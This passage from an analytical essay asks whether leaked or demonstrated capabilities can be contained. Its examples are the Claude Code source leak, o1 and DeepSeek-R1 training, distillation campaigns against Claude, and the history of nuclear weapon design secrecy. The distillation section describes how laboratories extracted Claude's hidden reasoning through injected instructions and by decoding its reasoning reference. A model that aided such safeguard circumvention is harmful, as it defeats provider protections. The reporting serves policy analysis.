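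No court is known to have ruled on any of this. At the end of April, when claw-code was still online, Jenkins called the question legally untested. A takedown notice would not settle it, because GitHub checks little beyond whether a notice meets the formal requirements. If Jin filed a counter-notice, GitHub would restore the code unless Anthropic went to court within 10 to 14 days.

Anthropic may not want to sue people who build on the leaked code. Ball observes that it would have to argue nearly the opposite of what it argued when authors sued it over pirated books. In that case, Anthropic argued that the piracy should not matter if it later put the books to a sufficiently new use. The judge rejected that argument, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion.

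Some companies that doubt their copyright in AI-written code now rely more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. Trade secret law can protect ideas as well as their expression, but only while they remain secret, so it offers little help once thousands of strangers have read the code.

### Whether the takedown spread the code

An attempt to suppress information can publicise it, as the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did. This is often called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Anthropic's takedown drew angry coverage, and the technology writer Gergely Orosz called it an abuse of the law. Readers of that coverage also learned that the code existed and that copies had survived.

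But the code was famous before GitHub received the notice. Jin reported that his repository gained 50,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within two hours of publication, and Freire reports 100,000 in a day. By June the total was about 193,000, so roughly half had come on the first day. Stars are an imperfect measure, since adding one takes a single click, and Jin's repository had at first held the leaked code itself. The code's contents also drew attention. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reported that the tool logged when users swore at it.

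The takedown therefore cannot have caused most of the early interest, but it may have increased later interest. Measuring that effect would require hourly download figures from before and after the notice, or a similar leak that the owner did not try to take down. The 2025 leak is a weak comparison because Anthropic sent a notice then too, and the tool was new and had fewer users.

Fear of enforcement had a clearer effect on what people shared. Jin says that worry about legal action led him to rewrite the code, producing a version that may not infringe copyright, and to stop using the leaked files as his project's main source. Copyright thus removed the original from one of the most popular places to find it, but also encouraged a substitute that was harder to recall.

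### What remained after the leak

Users already had Claude Code in compressed form, and outsiders had partly reverse-engineered it. The leak added a readable version of the whole program, along with features that Anthropic had not yet released. It did not expose the weights of the Claude models, so nobody could use the leaked files to run Claude independently. Anthropic said that the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials.

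The leaked code itself became more outdated with each update to Claude Code, which also limits the security risk. Bloomberg cites a warning from the security company Tanium that attackers could study how the tool handles local files and how its guardrails work, but Anthropic can change both in a new version. The tool depends on models that run on Anthropic's servers, so the company could also refuse requests from old versions. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot block their use in this way.

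Axios considered the product roadmap the main new information for competitors. The code contained dozens of switches for unreleased features that seemed finished, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. A roadmap loses its value quickly, because the company eventually either drops a feature or releases it for everyone to see. Cherny said most of Anthropic's experiments are never released. But a rival that used the leak to start work on a feature months early would keep that head start even after the roadmap became worthless.

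The design ideas will probably last longest. Jenkins writes that the leak made clear for the first time how Claude Code assembles the context it gives the model. It also exposed how the tool turns a request into a series of actions, updating its own instructions along the way. These methods can help anyone building a similar agent, even if Claude Code changes or disappears, and an engineer who understands them no longer needs the files. The lasting harm to Anthropic depends on how soon competitors would have worked out the same methods. Outsiders will find that hard to judge, because a competitor can use an idea without copying any code.

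## Demonstrated techniques: reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

When OpenAI announced its o1 model on September 12, 2024, it gave competitors less to copy than Anthropic later did by accident with Claude Code. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, did not publish the training method, and hid the raw text the model generated before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores on many tests, and let anyone download the weights. A capability can therefore spread even when its developer has released little more than a demonstration, although it is hard to tell how much the demonstration helped.

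### What OpenAI disclosed

o1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The basic idea was not new. As Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out, people had been telling models to "think step by step" since a paper in May 2022 introduced the trick. OpenAI went further and trained the model to reason well through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward.

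OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported large gains by o1 over the earlier model GPT-4o. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for the strongest high school students, GPT-4o scored about 9% with one attempt per problem, and o1 scored 74%. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile and o1 in the 89th.

The announcement also included two graphs of o1's AIME score, one against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used to reason about each problem. Scores rose smoothly in both. OpenAI did not explain what it had rewarded, which problems it had used or how its algorithm worked. Users saw a summary instead of the raw reasoning. OpenAI said that it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the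 model to make that text presentable. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the text.

### DeepSeek's recipe

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explained how DeepSeek trained its model. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had already trained to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check.

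At each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, leaving aside a separate reward for using the required format. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

Score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

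If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, and it limits the size of each change. This doesn't require anyone to write out an example of good reasoning. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

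DeepSeek first used this procedure alone to produce an experimental model, R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back and check its work, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They next trained it on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

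Guo and colleagues put the cost of all this at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of training the base model, which has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The recipe was cheap only for those who already had a strong base model, but DeepSeek had published one.

The table compares both DeepSeek models with a later version of o1, from December 2024. All figures are percentages except those for Codeforces, which are percentile ranks.

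| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 96.6 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 48.9 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

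R1's lead over o1 on AIME is less than a tenth of one problem on a 15-problem exam, so the two models were effectively tied. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, and the test conditions may have differed. R1 did best on mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can easily check answers, and fell well short of o1 on factual recall. DeepSeek's method apparently reproduced o1's reasoning skill but not all of its knowledge.

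### What rivals learn from an announcement

A rival can learn from the fact that an approach works, from published descriptions of the method, or from the model's outputs. OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 revealed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works, and hiding the model's reasoning could not keep that secret. The idea was already popular. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. From the announcement, those laboratories learned that the combination worked, roughly how much it improved results, and that using more computation kept helping.

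Such news narrows the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has eight ideas for improving reasoning, that only one works, and that each takes two months to test. Testing them one after another, the laboratory would need nine months on average to find the one that works. An announcement that ruled out all but two would cut the average to three months. It would also remove the worry that none of the eight works, which might have kept the laboratory from funding the search.

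OpenAI published no usable description of its method, but other researchers had described parts of such a method. The technique of having a model reason step by step was two years old, and DeepSeek's researchers had introduced GRPO in an earlier paper. The R1 paper also became publicly available in January 2025.

That paper helped people improve models that were already in circulation. Guo and colleagues used their 800,000 examples to train six existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. The trained models reasoned better than the standard versions. Released weights can therefore become more dangerous when somebody publishes a better way to train them further.

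### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's outputs, and customers can save them. Raw reasoning is better training material than answers alone because it shows the student each step. Concealing the reasoning therefore gives a developer some protection against distillation, although others can still see that the approach works.

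In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to send Claude over 16 million queries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five:

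| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, and used the results to train three generations of Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back into the full text of the reasoning. Both companies also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers,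 so the totals include questions from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says that both companies trained on Claude's responses to these requests.

A laboratory can obtain Claude's outputs without querying it directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, which had collected them from people who used Claude through other companies' applications. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to harvest its customers' conversations.

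On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*) and said it leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*).

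China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also accused the security agencies of intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports.

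The ministry defended distillation in general and did not answer the specific claims about fake accounts and resold transcripts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check how it linked accounts to them. Even if its totals for the text taken are accurate, they do not measure how much that text improved the companies' models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes it plausible that distillation helped, but does not show that it is the core of Chinese development.

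### Why closing accounts does not recall outputs

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Even a ban that nobody could evade would only stop further collection. The transcripts already collected are ordinary text files on someone else's computers. Once a laboratory has trained a model on them, deleting the files does not change the model. If the laboratory then publishes the model's weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done, everyone who downloads them benefits too.

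Collection can also be very fast. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to Anthropic. At that rate it would take about seven hours to collect 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve the six smaller models. Many exchanges would be useless for training, so a usable dataset of that size would take longer. Still, if a provider takes a week to notice a campaign this large, the campaign has probably already collected a valuable dataset.

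Providers therefore try to make outputs less useful before releasing them. Anthropic says that Claude now summarises its reasoning, and that a newer model, Fable 5.1, stops new accounts from editing the text that comes before the reasoning, a common way of getting the model to reveal it. The Russian magazine Xakep reports that the US agencies advised companies to supplement bans and usage limits by giving suspected accounts worse answers or a weaker model. They recommended doing this without warning, so that the operators would not notice and change their methods. Worse answers would reduce the value of what the operators collected from then on, but not of what they already had.

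Such defences can also make products harder for honest customers to use. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against ease of use. One company's defences may also only shift the copying to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. When several companies' models have the same skill, how hard that skill is to copy depends largely on the least protected model.

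Blocking a laboratory that depends on distillation cannot recall the outputs it has already collected, but it can slow the laboratory's later progress, because those outputs lose relevance and it needs newer ones. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### What rivals would have found anyway

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs. According to Guo and colleagues, it came within two points of o1 on AIME without any stage of imitation, and the training data for its base model ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. If both statements are true, R1-Zero cannot have learned from o1's answers. R1-Zero is also evidence against the view that distillation is the core of every Chinese advance.

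The base model could have learned from older OpenAI models, though. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but say they did not include these answers on purpose. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically harvested outputs. That accusation does not show that the outputs went into R1. Researchers can test whether the recipe works by repeating the reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's published base model, but this would not show where the base model's abilities came from.

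Even if DeepSeek used none of o1's outputs, it may have benefited from knowing that o1 worked. The timing of similar work does not settle the question. Alibaba's Qwen team had published its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, by the end of 2024. Two groups releasing such models within about four months of o1 might mean that the whole field was close to the idea, or that both groups reacted to OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek's training runs were short enough to fit either explanation. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 another 80, less than 12 days in all, so DeepSeek could have started those runs well after September and still finished by January. It had first tried the method on a smaller model, but Guo and colleagues do not say when.

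Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, mentions a rumour that OpenAI had something like o1 for some months before announcing it. If so, DeepSeek was more than four months behind OpenAI's discovery. No rival would have published an equivalent in the months before the announcement, while two did soon after it, which would be weak evidence that the announcement helped them.

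Nobody outside DeepSeek can say more about how much o1 sped up R1 without seeing DeepSeek's plans and budgets from before September 2024, and even those would not show what it would have done if OpenAI had stayed silent. If DeepSeek would otherwise have needed five months from that date, the demonstration brought R1 forward by about one month. If it would have needed 16 months, the gain was a year. In both cases, the head start ends when independent rediscovery would have happened anyway, and only what people did with the capability in the meantime remains irreversible. For o1, these uses were mostly commercial. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, judged that R1 matching o1 posed little specific risk because the skill was general reasoning.

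### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can learn from a demonstration too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability, such as a demonstration by a leading laboratory, and its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare.

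Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She is open to each of these measures but does not expect them to prevent misuse indefinitely. Although training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast, and a terrorist needs only a fixed level. Toner estimates that a task that once required a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a high-end gaming chip in just a couple of years.

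Controls would therefore have to cover more people and computers every year, becoming more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

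She does support modest delays, such as the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Better forecasting would also lengthen the buffer by letting preparations start sooner. Her examples of preparation include helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

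A buffer only provides time, and governments and companies can waste it. Adler raised this problem in May 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. He expected other developers to reach the same level soon and warned that one of them might let anyone download its model. At the time, safety testing by US developers was entirely voluntary.

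In the earlier example, work on a two-year countermeasure began immediately, and people were still exposed for 20 months. Each month of delay in starting that work would add a month of exposure. Delaying a model's spread by three months therefore achieves nothing if officials respond by starting three months later.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or the defences prove very hard to build. She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. DeepSeek's work on the Qwen and Llama models showed that a new technique can suddenly make such models much better at reasoning.

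A company that keeps a dangerous new capability secret may slow its rivals, but the people who would build the defences don't know they need to start. Adler points out that some developer may already have an unannounced model with such a capability. Warning defenders privately would let them begin without telling every competitor what works, as long as few enough people need to know.

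## Nuclear weapon design: publication, court orders and lost skills

The United States disclosed the most valuable fact about the atomic bomb, that it worked, by using it in August 1945. Until then, any government that considered building one risked spending a fortune on something that might fail. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), British and American physicists expected success during the war, but few of their French, German and Soviet colleagues seem to have shared that confidence. Neither the German nor the Soviet government thought a bomb feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into an all-out programme. The bombings had also made the United States look more threatening, so proof that a bomb worked cannot alone explain the change.

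Other governments learned more from each later test about who could build a bomb. Many people in France had thought that building one was too ambitious for any country but a superpower. Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief, and the French government committed to a programme in 1954. China's test in 1964 showed that a country did not have to be highly industrialised to build one.

Days after the bombings, the US government also published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It wanted to inform public debate and discourage lurid speculation, but the decision alarmed the more cautious British government. Readers learned that the project had produced two materials that could fuel a bomb. Later programmes could therefore safely begin with just one, which MacKenzie thinks considerably helped the Soviet Union.

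### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any country that might follow. In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, one of the two American weapon design centres, set out to learn how far such a country could get with public information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the project.

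Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons, and added a third, Robert Selden, in March 1965. Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon powerful enough that a few copies would change a small nation's position in the world. They could use the laboratory's computers, but only unclassified information. The committee that oversaw them communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

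The students had more help with testing than a small country would. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they described each test they wanted in writing, and an intermediary took the description to experienced designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. A real programme would have to run its own experiments, and some would presumably fail for reasons unrelated to the design.

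Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" the following April. They then spent months briefing government agencies without being told whether their design would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, a veteran designer, James Frank, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

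Nobody built the weapon. The design apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the parts, but the experts judged it on paper. The physicists also did not have to obtain plutonium, which the project's report called the major expense. The report put the cost at about $60 million for the plants, plus $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred.

Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. Frank was more cautious. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists, the three physicists also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later research on explosives and reactors.

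The government still keeps the physicists' bibliography secret, even though every item on it was public when they read it. The secrecy makes sense if the bibliography is an attention hazard. Anyone can look for the same books and papers, but a list of the ones that proved useful would save them much of the search.

### United States v. The Progressive

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works only from public sources. The three physicists needed security clearances to read their own notes. In 1979, the government used the same law to stop a magazine from publishing an article.

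The magazine was *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used unclassified reading and interviews to develop a theory of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy did more to shield the weapons programme from public debate than to protect the public. After the Department of Energy learned of the draft, the government asked a federal court for a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26.

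American courts almost never allow a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government had argued that a threat of "grave and irreparable" injury to the public interest should be enough. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, applied a stricter test, that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

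Warren ruled that Morland's article met this test. He noted that the Pentagon Papers were historical and that no statute had clearly authorised an injunction in that case. He conceded that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. That possible saving of time does not seem to be damage that would surely and immediately follow. He seems to have decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. A judge can also lift an injunction later, but cannot withdraw an article that people have read.

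The injunction bound only the magazine and the people working with it. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping the defence, found a report on hydrogen weapons on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a small Madison daily, printed the letter on September 16. The government moved to drop the case the next day, before an appeals court had ruled on Warren's reasoning, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

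The government had gained about six months. Defenders could do little with the time, since a hydrogen bomb has no equivalent of a software patch, and no agency is known to have been working on anything that the delay would have let it finish. The delay could still have helped by slowing a country that was about to use the article. The next country to announce a hydrogen bomb test was India, in 1998, and many outside experts doubt that its bomb worked as intended. Even if Indian scientists had relied on Morland's article, six months would have been a small part of the 19 years between its publication and the test.

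The lawsuit also caused some of the damage it was meant to prevent. MacKenzie writes that it drew attention to the article, amounted to official confirmation of some of Morland's guesses, and turned collecting such information into a libertarian cause. By the late 1980s, readers could buy an illustrated coffee-table book on the subject. A freelance writer's guesses might have been wrong, and a foreign government would have had to check them. The Department of Energy did part of that checking when it went to court to suppress the article.

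### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the bomb could be "uninvented" even if nobody can recall the design information. They accepted that the contents of physics textbooks would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But a working weapon also depends on the tacit knowledge of designers and machinists. If a country stopped designing and making weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with these skills would die without having taught anyone. Their successors would still have the drawings and reports but would have to relearn the rest by trial and error, so their work would be partly a second invention.

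During the wartime project, designing a bomb proved harder than some physicists had expected. Eugene Wigner thought it would be easy once someone had made the material, so he advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after Los Alamos opened, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Gaps in nuclear physics caused some of the difficulty, but most of the hardest problems were in engineering.

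MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers relied on computer models with up to a million lines of code, but they still counted a prediction of a weapon's power as "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured result. Where the models fell short, they used what they called judgement. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up. New designers had to work alongside older colleagues for about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Interviewees estimated that the country had between fifty and seventy good designers.

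These people had a motive to stress the limits of written knowledge, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and a ban would be more acceptable if computer models could replace testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but notes that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to defend their models.

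Skill also spreads much more slowly than a file, because one surviving designer can teach only a few people. Suppose each designer can train two newcomers at a time and training takes ten years. If nobody retires or dies, a country with one designer would have three after ten years, nine after twenty and 27 after thirty. It would need nearly four decades to get back to fifty.

People may also fail to notice that they are losing a skill. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Former staff recalled that, as some of the older designers left, younger ones came to trust their computer models completely. They discovered the error only after testing resumed, when one explosion showed that the models had badly underestimated how much some weapons deteriorated with age. The result cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

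### What later programmes had to relearn

If documents were enough, a country that obtained a proven design should have needed far less time than the inventors. MacKenzie gives dates for the programmes that historians know best:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb |
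| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design information |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and a few design papers |

The Soviet description came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than relying on his own team's ideas. He asked for 70 people, which officials thought was a lot, but eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

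The British also meant to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Fuchs and other scientists who had returned from Los Alamos wrote a working manual from memory. Even so, the British had to solve many practical problems again, twice changed the design, and never made an exact copy. In 1944, they had planned an atomic research centre with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952, the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on the weapon.

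Pakistan seems to have had a similar experience. American officials said China had given it the full design of a bomb China had already tested, but Pakistani engineers took several years to master part of it. An unnamed US official compared the design to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first attempt.

However, the table does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. If contact with experienced people were decisive, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, and France, which had neither. Instead, Britain took as long as France and a year longer than the Soviet Union. Stalin gave his programme enormous resources, while other British institutions held back skilled staff from Britain's, so money and priority may have mattered more than inherited knowledge.

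Livermore's early failures are also weaker evidence than they first seem. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis stresses that the laboratory's designers had access to everything written at Los Alamos and still failed in their first two tests, in 1953. The first explosion was so feeble that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore chose to try something new instead of copying a design that worked, and experienced designers might have failed at that too.

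Two other facts count against a strong version of the argument. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded in their first nuclear tests, which would be surprising if people could learn the craft only from a teacher. North Korea is an exception, since many experts regard its weak first explosion in 2006 as a partial failure. Most later countries also moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. Between their first atomic and first hydrogen tests, the United States took seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, France eight and China three. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge may play a smaller role in this second step. If so, Warren had more reason to worry about an article on the hydrogen bomb than about one on the atomic bomb. But a country needs a working atomic bomb before it can build a hydrogen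 bomb, so the article would have been of little use to a country without one.

### Materials as a separate barrier

The years in the table include the time each country spent making plutonium or enriched uranium, so MacKenzie declines to estimate how long design alone would take a country that already had the material. Making the material usually cost far more than designing the bomb, and no description of a bomb can supply the workers, plants and electricity needed. During the war, 45,000 people built the reactors that made American plutonium. The uranium plant in Tennessee used more electricity in 1945 than Canada generated in the whole war.

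Iraq shows how hard it is to separate the two barriers. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies. When inspectors arrived in 1991, after the Gulf War, it had neither a finished design nor enough material. MacKenzie attributes much of this to a shortage of skilled people, which slowed both kinds of work. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme to seek its material by a harder route. Nobody can say how far the programme would have got by 1991 without the raid.

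Dennis raises the same doubt about Libya. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but it is unclear who there could have used it. A buyer who could not run the equipment alone would have depended on the seller for every skill.

Inspectors can count and guard uranium but not skill. However, a thief or a corrupt official can hand over uranium quickly, while skill takes years to acquire. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, they worried that controls on such material had broken down in the former Soviet Union. They could not rule out that a group which bought some might assemble a crude weapon without repeating the long development of earlier programmes. Those programmes are weak evidence against this, because nearly all of them had to make their own material and wanted a reliable arsenal, not a single crude device.

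### Fogbank

The United States has had trouble remaking a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it uses in some warheads. Production ended around the close of the Cold War, and in the early 1990s officials decided to dismantle the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines.

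In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the NNSA recognised it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. The auditors wrote that the agency had lost the knowledge because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. The NNSA spent $69 million on production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

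The agency rejected that last statement in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe, but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had made rebuilding harder. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an organisation can keep a recipe and lose the people who knew how to make it work. By August 2009, the agency said it had resolved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

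Lost skill explains only part of the delay. GAO found that the agency had planned for the risk but had not carried out the plan properly. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because its construction schedule was unrealistic. Managers failed to use a small pilot plant to find problems early, and they developed a substitute material late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, read the audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. The agency would have needed to build a new plant even if it had kept all the original staff.

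Fogbank is therefore good evidence that a gap in production adds cost and delay, but it doesn't establish how much of either comes from forgetting. It is also a mild case, because the gap lasted less than two decades, the rest of the weapons programme continued, and the engineers knew exactly which material they were trying to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a gap of two generations in the whole activity.

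### What a successor would still have

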